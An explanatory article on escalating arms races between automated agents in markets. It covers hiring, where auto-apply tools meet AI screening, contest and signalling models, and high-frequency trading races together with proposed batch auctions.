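# Arms races between automated agents in two-sided matching markets

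## What is an arms race between automated agents in a matching market?

An arms race between automated agents is a contest in which people or firms keep improving the software that acts for them in a market, while others' responses keep cancelling their gains. Hiring is a current example. Job seekers who hear nothing back from employers buy tools that apply to as many open jobs as they can find. Recruiters then receive more applications than they can read, so they filter them with AI. The filter rejects more people, who then apply to still more jobs. Daniel Chait, who runs the recruiting-software company Greenhouse, described this cycle and calls it the "AI doom loop" (Royle, 2026, *Greenhouse CEO says job seekers are paying $20 to apply*).

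The applications change in content as well as in number. *Job applicants know AI is reading their CV* (Cawley, 2026) reported that applicants rewrite their files to get past the automated first screening. A few weeks earlier, *Neither side thinks hiring is working* (Cawley, 2026) had described young job seekers who rewrite theirs because they worry about sounding like AI. *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, 2026) quoted Dan Shapero, the chief executive of LinkedIn, who told a conference that employers face a "sea of applicants" who look much alike because they all use the same sort of tool to show what they think the employer wants. *AI didn’t fix hiring. It built a bigger black hole* (Warnock, 2026) described an imagined candidate's experience, in which AI writes the job posting and the résumé, software screens the résumé, a bot holds the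 interview, and nobody calls. Chait, Shapero and Warnock all make their living from recruiting, so their complaints are better evidence that the loop exists than of how much damage it does.

### Agents and principals

An agent is software that acts in a market on someone's behalf, and its principal is the person or firm it acts for. For example, a program that places a bid in the last seconds of an online auction is an agent, and the bidder who uses it is the principal. Many agents follow a few fixed rules. An AI agent runs on a language model, so it can take instructions in ordinary sentences and work through many steps without a human directing each one. LaMontagne, in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, gives the example of an agent that asks a customer about cover and budget, compares insurance policies, negotiates with the insurers and buys a policy. *The Coasean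 Singularity?*, by the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, uses "agent" only for AI systems. A definition that also includes simpler programs is more useful for comparing markets, because trading programs and ticket bots were in arms races before language models existed.

It also matters who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which users control and take from platform to platform, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which the platform hosting the transaction provides, much as a bowling alley rents out shoes. A job seeker's auto-apply tool is a bring-your-own agent. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, which narrows a pool of applicants for a recruiter, is a bowling-shoe agent. Platform-provided agents have better access to the platform's data and take little effort to set up, but they may steer users towards whatever suits the platform.

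### Matching markets

In a two-sided market, a platform brings together two groups that need each other. A food-delivery app, for example, needs restaurants to attract diners and diners to attract restaurants. A diner can order from any open restaurant on the app that is near enough, and restaurants will cook for anyone who pays.

In a matching market, choosing what you want is not enough, even if you can afford it, because "you also have to be chosen". This definition comes from *The Theory and Practice of Market Design* (Roth, 2012), the prize lecture of Alvin Roth, who shared the 2012 Nobel prize in economics for work on such markets. Roth contrasts them with the New York Stock Exchange, where someone who buys a hundred shares does not have to apply for them or persuade the seller to choose them as the buyer, because the price alone determines who gets the shares. Stanford does not raise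 its tuition fees until just enough students still want to come. It sets fees at which far more people want to attend than it has room for, and then chooses among them. Jobs are also allocated in a matching market. Engineers can't work at Google unless it hires them, and Google can't be sure of getting the engineers it wants, because Facebook wants them too.

Agarwal and Somaini (2021), in *Empirical Models of Non-Transferable Utility Matching*, make the same point in terms of consent. In a matching market, both parties must agree, both care who the other is, and price alone does not determine who gets a place. Ordinary sellers rarely care who their customers are if they pay the asking price, but a baker hiring an apprentice does not just take whoever will work for the least money.

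### Signals, congestion, rents and equilibrium

If each side has to choose, each needs information that only the other side has, so it relies on signals. A signal is something observable that suggests hidden quality, as full tables at lunchtime suggest that a restaurant is good. Galdin and Silbert (2025) study writing as a signal in job applications and college essays. A careful, tailored letter used to take time to write, and a reader could learn something from the writer's willingness to spend that time. Language models made such letters quick to produce.

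Manipulation means changing a signal without changing the quality it is meant to show. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) makes this precise by describing each applicant with three traits. The first is credentials and work history, which the employer sees. The other two are hidden from the employer. One is the applicant's other productive qualities, and the other is the ability to produce favourable application materials easily, which adds nothing to the work. A surgeon who is good with AI writing tools, for example, may have an excellent résumé that doesn't reflect skill in surgery. An employer therefore cannot tell which hidden trait produced an impressive application. Some AI help does the opposite of manipulation. Qian and Yu cite work by Wiles and colleagues, who found that writing assistance increased hiring because it made résumés clearer.

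Congestion occurs when one side of a market receives more offers or messages than it can evaluate. Someone who advertises a flat on a popular site might wake up to 400 messages, read the first 20 and choose from those, even though the best tenant is probably among the other 380. Roth (2008), in *What have we learned from market design?*, treats congestion as a danger that comes with success. A marketplace has to attract a large share of the possible participants, but each of them must still be able to consider enough alternatives to find a good one. AI agents make congestion worse wherever they make sending a message less work than reading one. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an applicant who uses AI to customise a cover letter saves effort, while the employer has to put more effort into screening.

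A rent is a gain above what it takes to draw someone into a market. Suppose a concert hall sells a seat for $80 and some fan would pay $200. Whoever gets the seat first can resell it and keep most of the $120 difference for a few minutes' work. People will spend money to get the seat first, for instance on faster software, and that spending can use up the rent.

An equilibrium is a state in which no participant gains by changing behaviour alone. If the front row at a concert stands up to see better, the second row stands too, and so on until everyone is standing with roughly the view they had before. Everyone would be more comfortable if they all sat, but anyone who sits down alone sees nothing. Shahidi and colleagues warn that, similarly, each consumer and firm may be right to adopt an AI agent, and the outcome may still be worse than it could have been.

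### Rivals and opponents

A useful classification of arms races comes from biology. In *Arms races between and within species*, Dawkins and Krebs start with predators and prey. An improvement in the predator changes the pressure on the prey, which evolves a counter-adaptation. If this continues in both directions, the result can be a runaway escalation. Dawkins and Krebs distinguish symmetric races, such as between males competing with other males, from asymmetric ones, such as between cuckoos and the birds whose nests they use.

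Markets have both rivals and opponents. Traders who all want to buy the same underpriced share are rivals, on the same side of the market and investing in similar equipment. An applicant and a screener are opponents, because the applicant wants to get through and the screener wants to find out who deserves to. When one of them gets a better tool, the other needs a different kind of tool to respond.

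A race between rivals can do harm even if nobody deceives anybody. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) models the market for research assistants who hope to enter doctoral programmes. When a professor uses AI to raise an assistant's visible output, every other assistant looks a little worse by comparison. The other professors then do the same, and the group ends up worse off even though each decision is sensible.

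Between opponents, the outcome depends a lot on how badly each side needs to win. Dawkins and Krebs call this the life-dinner principle. The rabbit runs for its life and the fox only for its dinner, so the rabbit may out-evolve the fox. A ticket reseller whose whole income depends on getting past a purchase limit is roughly in the rabbit's position, while the box office that set the limit earns the face value whoever buys the ticket.

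Real markets usually contain both kinds of race at once. In a stock market, for example, news can make the price of a firm's posted offer to sell too low. As the Richmond Fed describes it, the firm sends a message to cancel the offer while other firms send messages to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the first to arrive wins. The buyers are therefore racing one another as well as the seller.

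Hiring also mixes competition within each side with competition between the sides. Applicants compete with each other and try to get past screeners. Employers compete with each other too. Royle quotes the head of an AI company who loses the best candidates to other firms before he has got through more than a small part of the pile. One action can belong to both races. An applicant may polish a CV only to keep up with other applicants, not to fool the employer, but the employer's filter still has to deal with the polished CV.

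### What the agents compete for

**Priority in time** matters wherever a market serves people in order of arrival. The person whose program is a thousandth of a second faster gets the whole prize, even if they are no better than the others and not willing to pay more.

**The other side's attention** is scarce in a congested market. An agent can try to get more of it by sending more messages or by reaching the top of the list, where people look first. Both tactics work less well once everyone uses them.

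**The other side's beliefs about quality** determine what happens after that side has looked at a possible match. If a program does the judging, its "belief" is the score it assigns. Agents compete to influence these beliefs by improving the signals they send, honestly or dishonestly, and by conversing with the other side. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) introduces a screening procedure in which a candidate's agent and an employer's agent exchange evidence before deciding whether the application goes forward to a human.

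| Market | Main races | What the agents compete for | Must both sides choose each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic trading | Traders against traders, and buyers against the firm whose offer is out of date | Priority in time | No |
| Ticket bots | Resellers against fans and other resellers, and resellers against the seller's checks | Priority in time, and the seller's belief that the buyer is an ordinary fan | No |
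| Ad fraud | Sellers of fake traffic against advertisers | The advertiser's belief that a person saw or clicked the advertisement | No |
| Search spam | Websites against websites, and websites against the search engine | Searchers' attention, by way of the search engine's estimate of quality | No |
| Hiring | Applicants against applicants, employers against employers, and applicants against screeners | All three | Yes |

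Ad fraud is the oddest example because the advertiser is paying for attention, but the fraudster doesn't need to attract any. Shahidi and colleagues note that views and clicks set the price of advertising and that software can produce both, so the fraudster only has to convince the advertiser that a person was there. In search spam, which Shahidi and colleagues call "black-hat" optimisation, a false signal instead brings in real visitors.

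### What stocks and tickets can teach about hiring

Stocks, concert tickets, advertising and search are not matching markets in the strict sense, because in each of them at least one side does not choose whom it deals with. A share goes to whoever meets the price. When a concert hall charges less than fans would pay, price and place in the queue together decide who gets in, but the hall does not choose among the fans. An advertiser may care a great deal who sees an advertisement, but the viewers do not choose the advertiser. A searcher chooses a website, but the website will take any visitor.

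Trading and ticket sales are still worth studying because each isolates something that hiring mixes together. Trading shows what happens under a first-come, first-served rule when everyone can buy speed. Cramton, Budish and Shim argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that the race is a symptom of flawed market design. Any employer who reads applications in order of arrival uses a slower version of the same rule. Ticket sales show that when a price is set below what people would pay, buyers use software to capture the difference. A desirable job at a fixed wage also has more willing applicants than openings.

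The comparison with stock trading fails here because an employer, unlike someone selling shares, loses something by not knowing how keen the other side is. Shahidi and colleagues observe that an action such as applying for a job is valuable partly as a signal, and Chait complains in Royle that recruiters can no longer tell a serious applicant from one who auto-applied to a thousand jobs overnight. Search and advertising are closer to hiring than stocks are in this respect, since they too depend on signals that software can fake.

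Even a simple race to act first does more harm when people have to choose each other. Roth describes one that American hospitals ran without software. Around 1900, new doctors began taking first jobs as hospital interns, which they looked for at about the time they graduated. Hospitals started making offers a little earlier than their main competitors, and the usual date moved to the middle of the final year by the 1930s and to two years before graduation by 1940. A trader who buys early still gets the same share, but a hospital that hired two years early could not know how good a doctor it was getting. A top student might also accept a post in surgery and only later discover a tendency to faint at the sight of blood. Editorials in the medical journals asked hospitals not to move their offers any earlier, and everyone agreed, but the dates kept moving.

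In 1945 the medical schools, a third party, stopped the race to make earlier offers by withholding transcripts and references until a fixed date. Offers then went out at about the same time, and the market became congested instead. Students held one offer while they waited for a better one, waiting lists did not move, and hospitals shortened the time they allowed for an answer. By 1950 hospitals considered twelve hours too long. The congestion ended only when the participants set up a central clearinghouse, which collected ranked preferences from students and hospitals and worked out all the matches together.

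## Why do both sides keep escalating, and where can it stop?

The hospitals that agreed not to make offers any earlier, but did so anyway, were each acting sensibly, because any hospital that waited lost good candidates to one that didn't. Economists and computer scientists have built small models of this kind of trap, and three of them explain much of the escalation between automated agents: a contest for a prize, many senders competing for a busy reader's attention, and a report that its author can inflate.

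### A contest for a prize

The economist Gordon Tullock modelled rivals who spend money to win something that only one of them can have. As in a raffle, each rival's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending, and nobody gets a refund. Economists call the part of the prize that rivals use up in competing for it "rent dissipation". Dickson traces the formal study of rent dissipation to Tullock's 1980 work and notes that it helps to estimate how much such contests cost society.

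Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth $100. If one spends $25, the other does best by also spending $25, which gives it an even chance of winning, worth $50, and an expected profit of $25. Spending $10 would reduce that profit to about $19, and spending $40 would reduce it to about $22. Neither gains by changing its spending alone, so this is the equilibrium, and together they spend $50. Both would prefer to spend $5 each, because their chances would still be even and each would expect a profit of $45. But if one spends only $5, the other can spend $17, win 77% of the time and expect a profit of $60.

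The same reasoning works for any number of rivals. Let V be the prize, x one rival's spending and X total spending. That rival's chance of winning is x/X, and one more dollar raises its expected winnings by V(X − x)/X². A rival keeps spending until that figure falls to one dollar. If all n rivals are equal, X is n times x, so each spends V(n − 1)/n². Ten rivals for a $100 prize therefore spend $9 each, or $90 in total, and each expects a profit of $1.

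The formula measures spending in dollars, regardless of how much effort a dollar buys. Suppose the ten rivals are sellers whose staff write to the same buyer, at a labor cost of $1 per message. Each seller sends nine messages. Then all of them get AI agents that can send a message for one cent, and each sends 900. Each seller still spends $9, and everyone's odds stay the same because their shares of the messages haven't changed. But the buyer now has 9,000 messages instead of 90, which at a minute each take 150 hours to read instead of an hour and a half.

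Sellers buy the agents anyway because the first one to have an agent does very well. In the earlier example with two rivals, suppose one gets a tool that cuts its cost of effort to a quarter. In the new equilibrium each spends $16, but the one with the tool wins 80% of the time and expects a profit of $64, while the other expects $4. The other then buys the tool too, and each again expects a profit of $25, minus what it paid for the tool.

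All this assumes equal rivals who know what the prize is worth, effort that produces nothing useful, a constant cost per unit of effort, and odds that depend only on each rival's share of the total effort. Economists have objected most to the assumptions about cost and odds. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) analyses a contest in which a fixed fraction of contestants win, luck matters as well as effort, and the cost of effort rises with its square. Total spending can then be a small fraction of the prizes' combined value or exceed it, depending on how large each prize is, though contestants free to spend nothing would be unlikely to accept an expected loss. In this model, halving the cost of effort doubles total spending, so cheaper tools can increase the rivals' own waste as well as the reader's.

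Timing also affects how much rivals spend. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) shows that if rivals move in turn, a handful of them is enough to use up almost the whole prize. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that in a contest of several rounds, such as a best-of-five series, expected spending always stays below the value of the prize. Part of the reason is that a rival who has fallen behind is discouraged by having less to fight for. Spending in a real market could be above or below the $90 benchmark.

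It is also unclear whether AI agents would play this equilibrium. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) collected fifteen studies that compare language models with people in strategic games. The models were mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. In a contest, these tendencies conflict, because a cooperative agent would spend less than the formula predicts. As of May 2026, nobody had published a study comparing language models with people in Tullock contests.

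### A crowd in front of a busy reader

The model has 100 applicants and 100 employers, and each employer has time to read ten applications. If more arrive, the employer reads ten of them at random. Applications are spread evenly, so if each applicant sends ten, every employer receives ten and reads them all.

| Everyone else sends | One applicant sends | That applicant gets read | Each of the others gets read |
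|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | about 92 | about 9 |
| 100 | 10 | about 1 | about 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

In the second row, the 99 ordinary applicants send 990 applications and the busy one sends 100, so each employer receives 10.9 on average and reads 10 of them, or 92%. The busy applicant gains 82 readings, while each of the others loses less than one, which none of them would notice. Whatever the others do, an applicant gets more applications read by applying everywhere, so everyone has a reason to do it. When they all do, each is back to ten readings but has sent ten times as many applications. An applicant who then goes back to sending ten carefully chosen applications has only one read.

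This is Tullock's raffle again, with 1,000 readings as the prize. Once employers have more applications than they can read, an applicant's share of the readings equals their share of the applications. Employers also lose information, which the raffle leaves out. At first, an employer that received an application knew it was among the applicant's ten favourites. On average each employer is one applicant's first choice, and an employer that reads everything it receives will see that person's application. When 100 applications arrive and the employer reads ten, it has a one-in-ten chance of reading the one from the person who wants the job most. Writing "you are my first choice" doesn't help, because anyone can write it to every employer.

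Faster reading would only partly solve this. *Signal to noise in matching markets* (Weinberg and Zou, 2016) models college admissions in which each student fits one college especially well and likes it best, but the college sees only a noisy sign of that fit. When students apply to more colleges, both sides can be worse off even if reading applications takes no effort, because an application no longer indicates that the student fits that college especially well. An employer whose AI agent reads all 100 applications would have the same problem.

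If reading does take effort, both sides waste effort. In *Managing congestion in matching markets*, Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria study a market in which applying and screening both take effort, and some applicants apply but are never screened. The market for new academic statisticians has a similar problem at the interview stage. According to *A Statistical Market-Design Framework for Academic Job Markets* (2026), a few candidates get several interviews and offers but can accept only one, while many departments search at length and hire nobody.

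Interviews for US medical residencies moved online in 2020–21 because of the pandemic, which saved applicants most of the expense of attending but saved hospitals much less. Morrill (2021) shows that if doctors accept more interviews and hospitals don't offer more, no doctor is better off and many may be worse off.

The weakest assumption in the example is that employers keep reading exactly ten applications, because real employers hire more people to read them. Bagga and Mann (2026), in *Job Search Technology, Selection, and Hiring*, found that specialists in recruiting and other personnel work rose from 4% of American business and financial staff in 1998 to nearly 9% in 2024. Applications also increased. In 1979–80, about 70% of unemployed applicants sent one to three applications in four weeks, and almost nobody sent more than ten. By 2021–22, almost 20% sent more than 20. Yet the labour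 market now produces about half as many hires from a given number of job seekers and vacancies as it did five decades ago.

Bagga and Mann blame the ease of applying, which lets employers be choosier and wait longer. They assume that employers want people who would be better workers anywhere, so the same applicants get rejected again and again. Other economists they cite assume that employers want whoever suits the particular job. In that case, more applications lead to better matches, and people find work about as fast as before. Bagga and Mann support their view by showing that the decline was steeper in industries that advertise more of their jobs online, but industries also differ in many other ways.

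There is more direct evidence that some additional applications are useless. In a field experiment in an online labour market, Horton, Vasserman and Watt (2024, *Reducing congestion in labor markets*) used a soft cap to cut the number of applicants by 11% and found no discernible effect on whether employers hired or how well the match turned out.

### A report that its author can inflate

Crowding would matter less if an application quickly showed how good the applicant was. In 1973, Michael Spence explained how a signal can do this even when applicants are willing to mislead. Suppose a certificate raises a worker's pay by $50, and earning it takes $30 worth of effort from an able worker and $80 from a less able one. Only able workers earn it, so employers can rely on it. If a new tool halves the effort for everyone, to $15 and $40, both kinds of worker get the certificate. Employers can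 restore the signal by asking for two certificates, which brings the effort back to $30 and $80. But if the tool cuts the effort to $5 for everyone, no number of certificates will separate able workers from the rest, because Spence's signal depends on each further certificate taking less effort for better applicants.

Reports often don't reveal quality reliably, because people differ in more than one way. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) distinguish between what people would do if nobody were judging them and their gaming ability, which is how easily they can improve on that. A report muddles the two, as an application does in Qian and Yu's model of hiring. As the stakes rise, or as manipulation gets easier, reports reveal more about gaming ability and less about the quality the reader cares about.

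In a simple model, an applicant's report equals their quality plus gaming, and quality has a variance (a measure of how much applicants differ) of 1. Suppose half the applicants inflate their reports by one point and the other half don't, so gaming has a variance of 0.25. If gaming is unrelated to quality, the best weight for a reader to put on the report is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the whole report, which is 1/1.25, or 0.8. An applicant whose report is one point above average is then probably about 0.8 of a point better than average. If half the applicants inflate by four points instead, gaming has a variance of 4 and the weight falls to 1/5, or 0.2.

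Now suppose everybody inflates their report by four points. Total gaming has doubled, but the reader can subtract four from every report and recover each person's quality exactly. Examiners make the same kind of correction when an exam turns out to be too easy. The reader loses information when people inflate by different amounts. In this model, an AI writing tool does little harm if everyone uses it equally well, and much more if only some applicants can afford it or know how to use it well.

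So far we have assumed a fixed amount of gaming. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) lets it grow with the weight that the reader gives the report, since people gain little by gaming a report that hardly counts. In its numerical example, gaming ability varies as much as quality. A reader who starts by giving reports full weight, 1, attracts so much gaming that the best weight drops to 0.5. At 0.5 people game less, the reports improve, and the best weight rises to 0.8. If the reader keeps adjusting, the weight goes to 0.61, then 0.73, and eventually settles at 0.68, where the race stops.

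A reader who could promise to stick to a weight of 0.59 would do better than at the resting point. There would be less gaming, and the average squared error would fall from about 0.32 to 0.29. The promise is hard to keep, because the reader's best weight on the cleaner reports would then be 0.74. It is even harder to keep when many readers compete. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that uses credit data less than its competitors puts itself at a disadvantage, and the same is presumably true of an employer.

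Computer scientists call the study of yes-or-no decisions, where the people being judged can respond to the rule, strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting people, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and may spend money or effort to change what the Jury will observe. In the paper's example, a school might select students by the number of books in their homes, because children from homes with more books have been found to do better at school. Parents could then fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

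Suppose the school wants families that really own at least 100 books, a place is worth $200 to a family, and books cost $4 each. The school can require 150 books. Families that own 100 buy another 50 for $200. A family that owns 99 would have to spend $204, so it doesn't. The school gets every decision right, but some deserving families have spent all they gained on unread books. Qian and Yu prove something similar for hiring, where the screening that is best for an employer can wipe out nearly everything applicants gain from being accepted.

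If books cost some families more than others, no single bar lets the school admit the right students from both groups. Families who pay $8 a book can afford only 25 more, so the school turns away those who really own between 100 and 124. If it lowers the bar to 125, families who pay $4 a book can get in when they really own only 75. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) examines this problem and considers a screener that subsidizes the group with higher manipulation costs.

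The bar was easy to calculate because the cost of reaching 150 books was just the price of the missing ones. For costs like this, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that comes as close as one likes to the best possible rule. For costs in general, they prove that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a very large class of problems is much easier than computer scientists believe. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under a similar assumption, no efficient method can always find even a rule that small changes would not improve. Both hardness results concern the worst case. Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimates of the spammers' costs were wrong.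 Still, a screener in a complicated market probably can't calculate a filter that ends the race in one move, and has to keep adjusting the filter as people respond.

Both kinds of model assume that gaming ability has no value to the reader, which is wrong for some jobs. An employer who needs someone to write with AI all day may want the person who used it to produce an impressive application. Frankel and Kartik find that a reader who cares enough about gaming ability should put more weight on the report, not less. The reassuring result about equal gaming also holds only if applications still reflect quality after they are polished. If a language model writes the whole letter and every letter comes out equally good, subtracting the effect of gaming reveals nothing about quality, and the reader should give the letter zero weight.

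### What brings escalation to a halt

**Rising costs** stop people from sending more. In the congestion example, suppose each reading is worth $1 to the applicant. By the contest formula, applicants stop at ten applications only if each one takes about 99 cents' worth of time or money. If it takes less than about ten cents' worth, they apply everywhere. Writing letters by hand kept many people near the first figure, and an auto-apply agent takes them below the second. A platform could restore the cost by charging a fee, a remedy that theorists proposed and that *Evaluating the Efficacy of Application Costs for Managing Congestion* set out to test. In Tullock's contest, a fee would reduce the number of messages but not what rivals spend. That spending would go to the platform instead of being lost as time spent writing useless messages.

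**A smaller prize** attracts less spending. With ten equal rivals, halving a $100 prize halves their total spending, from $90 to $45. A concert hall can remove most of a reseller's prize by charging what fans would pay, but an employer that cuts the wage until nobody competes for the job will be left with weaker applicants. Each rival's expected profit also shrinks as more rivals join. Before entry costs, it is V/n², where V is the prize and n is the number of rivals. If entering a $100 contest costs $4, the fifth rival just breaks even and a sixth stays out. The five rivals together spend $80 on competing and $20 on entry, which equals the whole prize.

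Inflating a report is pointless if the reader ignores it. When the reader gives reports a weight of 0.2, four points of inflation raise the reader's estimate by only 0.8 of a point. But in Frankel and Kartik's model, the reader never settles on ignoring reports completely, because nobody would then inflate them and they would be worth reading again. This only happens if inflating a report takes effort or money. If an AI agent polishes every letter automatically and for free, the letters will stay polished after employers stop reading them, and employers may turn to people they already know.

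**Changing the rules** can make the extra effort useless without anyone having to ignore the other side's messages. Suppose 100 firms each make one offer, all 100 applicants have applied everywhere, and the firms can't tell who is keen. If each firm picks at random, an applicant has a 99% chance of missing any one offer and a 37% chance of missing all of them, so about 63% get an offer. Dani, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Signaling Mechanisms for One-round Matching Markets*, instead have applicants send a ranked list of firms to a central service. The service tells each firm on the list how highly the applicant ranked it, and the firm makes its offer to whoever ranked it highest. An applicant can rank only one firm first, however many letters its agent writes. With long enough lists, about 75% of applicants get offers, and adding some randomness to the signals raises this to 78%.

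Some markets already ration signals in a simpler way. Economists looking for academic jobs may signal to two departments. The number for medical residency applicants depends on the specialty, with five in family medicine and 30 in orthopaedic surgery, according to *From signaling to interviews in random matching markets* (2025). The 75% and 78% come from a model in which applicants' favourites are spread at random over similar firms. But signals can backfire where almost everyone agrees on which firms are best. Dani and colleagues cite work by Kushnir in which preferences are nearly identical and known in advance, and signals cause firms to miscoordinate and reduce the number of matches.

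## How did trading algorithms turn speed into a race?

Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive, and trading firms have spent heavily to get theirs in a few millionths of a second earlier. Because exchanges' computers log every message, including the ones that arrive too late, economists can measure this race precisely. They have also proposed rule changes that would end it, and a few exchanges have tried some of them.

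### How an order book works

Stock exchanges usually use a continuous limit order book. A limit order is an instruction to buy or sell a certain number of shares at a stated price or better. If a new order matches one already waiting in the book, the two trade at the waiting order's price. Otherwise the new order joins the book, where orders with the best price trade first and, among orders at the same price, the oldest trades first. Traders can send or cancel orders at any moment.

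Many of the waiting orders come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell the same share all day. A market maker might offer to buy at $99.99 and sell at $100.01, a two-cent gap called the bid-ask spread. If the share is worth $100, an investor who wants to trade immediately loses one cent, which pays the market maker for being available.

### One race in numbers

Suppose five equally fast firms follow this share, and one of them is the market maker, offering 1,000 shares at $100.01. The price of a related security jumps in Chicago, and all five firms' computers calculate at the same instant that the share is now worth $100.11. The market maker sends a message to cancel its out-of-date offer, and the other four send messages to buy. If the cancellation arrives first, nobody trades. If a rival's order arrives first, the rival buys the 1,000 shares for ten cents less than each is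 worth and makes $100 at the market maker's expense. Traders call this sniping, and economists call it latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a message takes effect.

Everyone in this example has the same information, but the market maker has four opponents, so it loses the race 80% of the time, at an average cost of $80 per jump. It recovers this money from investors. If ten investors trade 1,000 shares each between one jump and the next, they pay the market maker $100, which leaves it with $20 after its sniping losses. Each of the four snipers has a one-in-five chance of winning $100, so each also expects $20. No firm would gain by changing roles, and the spread stays at two cents. Together the firms collect $100 per jump, all of it from investors.

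A firm slightly faster than the others would win every race and make $100 per jump instead of $20, until the others caught up. This example is based on a model by Cramton and colleagues, in which firms keep buying speed until their spending uses up the whole $100, so rent dissipation is complete.

Sniping also discourages market makers from offering many shares at once. A market maker loses ten times as much on an out-of-date offer of 10,000 shares as on one of 1,000, but few investors want to buy 10,000.

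### Faster traders, same prize

Cramton and colleagues looked for these opportunities in two securities that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies: a futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund that trades in New York. Over an hour or a minute, their prices move together almost perfectly. Over ten milliseconds (thousandths of a second), their typical correlation in 2011 was only 0.09, on a scale where 1 means that prices move in step and 0 means that their movements are unrelated. Light takes about four milliseconds to travel between the cities, so the New York price is briefly out of date after a jump in Chicago. Such opportunities arose about a thousand times a day and were worth about $75 million a year.

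The typical trading opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit on each one hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points per unit traded, and the number of opportunities rose and fell with how much prices were moving. Competition, which usually shrinks an easy profit, only raised the speed a firm needed to get it. In 2010, Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable between New York and Chicago, at an estimated cost of $300 million, which cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links soon cut the round trip to 8.5 milliseconds and made the cable obsolete.

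Cramton and colleagues blame the race on the exchange's rule rather than the traders. As long as orders can arrive at any instant and the exchange processes them one at a time, somebody is always first, even when all traders have the same equipment and see the same news.

### Counting the losers

Ordinary market data show orders that trade, join the list or leave it, but not orders that arrived too late, so they include the winner's order without showing that there was a race. To identify races, Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used the London Stock Exchange's message records, which Britain's financial regulator had obtained. The records cover the 350 largest companies over 43 trading days in 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages, including replies telling firms that they were too late. They counted a race when at least two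 participants went for the same share at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to be so close together in time that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first.

The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was between five and ten microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the message that arrived first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's system. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the average share's day but made up 22% of the trading volume. Six firms accounted for 82% of wins and 87% of losses, as one would expect if a few firms were nearly equal in speed and luck decided between them.

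The average race was worth only about £2, but races in British shares added up to about £60 million a year. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolated from this to about $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race. They estimate that ending latency arbitrage would make immediate trading 17% cheaper for investors. The saving would be only about £50 per £1 million traded, which is too little to matter to a household saving for retirement but might matter to a large pension fund.

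Trading firms disputed these figures. In *FCA Occasional Paper “Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading ‘Arms Race’”* (2020), a response to an earlier version of the study, FIA EPTA objected on behalf of 28 firms that in most races the market maker never tried to cancel. It took this as a sign that the market maker was happy to trade. Counting only races with an attempted cancellation, and leaving out closing auctions, would reduce the British total to about £13.5 million a year. FIA EPTA also pointed out that the London exchange had changed its systems since 2015 and handled only about 2.6% of the world's electronic share trading.

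The argument about cancellations is weaker than it looks, because a slow market maker may not bother to send a cancellation when it will lose the race anyway. Aquilina and colleagues also found that firms whose offers were taken in races lost money on those trades on average, while they made a little on other trades, so it is hard to believe they were happy with the races. The objection to the worldwide figure is stronger, since the figure extrapolates to all other exchanges from only nine weeks of data on one.

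### What automation did for investors

Electronic trading has made investing cheaper, as its defenders say. FIA EPTA credits it with cutting the average cost of a trade by more than half in ten years. Aquilina and colleagues agree that the change from human traders to computers clearly reduced costs, but in the research they cite, most of the reduction came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when the race was still a matter of milliseconds. Cramton and colleagues argue that spreads are wider than they need to be, not that they are wider than they were before computers. Investors benefit when a computer updates its prices all day without a salary, but they gain very little when it does so five microseconds sooner than another computer.

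### The flash crash of 2010

Speed also leaves less time to notice that something is going wrong. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Regulators who investigated described a feedback loop between programs. One program was selling a very large number of S&P 500 futures at a rate that depended on trading volume, not price. Fast trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This increased trading volume, so the first program sold faster.

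In *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, Budish (2023) gives that day as an example of exchanges' computers falling behind with their messages, and adds that programmers in a speed race have to sacrifice error checks. Slowing the market slightly would help with both problems, but it wouldn't by itself stop a program that sells more whenever others trade more. Interactions between algorithms can lead to panic, but programs that learn may also come to trade less aggressively against each other.

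### Batch auctions

Cramton and colleagues propose replacing the continuous order book with an auction every tenth of a second. During each interval, the exchange collects orders without matching them. It then finds the price at which buyers want as many shares as sellers are offering, and everyone who trades gets that price. Orders that don't trade can wait for the next auction.

Suppose an auction is held every 100 milliseconds and one firm is a millisecond faster than the market maker. Its lead matters only if news arrives during the one millisecond, near the end of the interval, when the fast firm still has time to act and the market maker does not. That is about 1% of news. The rest of the time, either both firms can respond before the auction or neither can.

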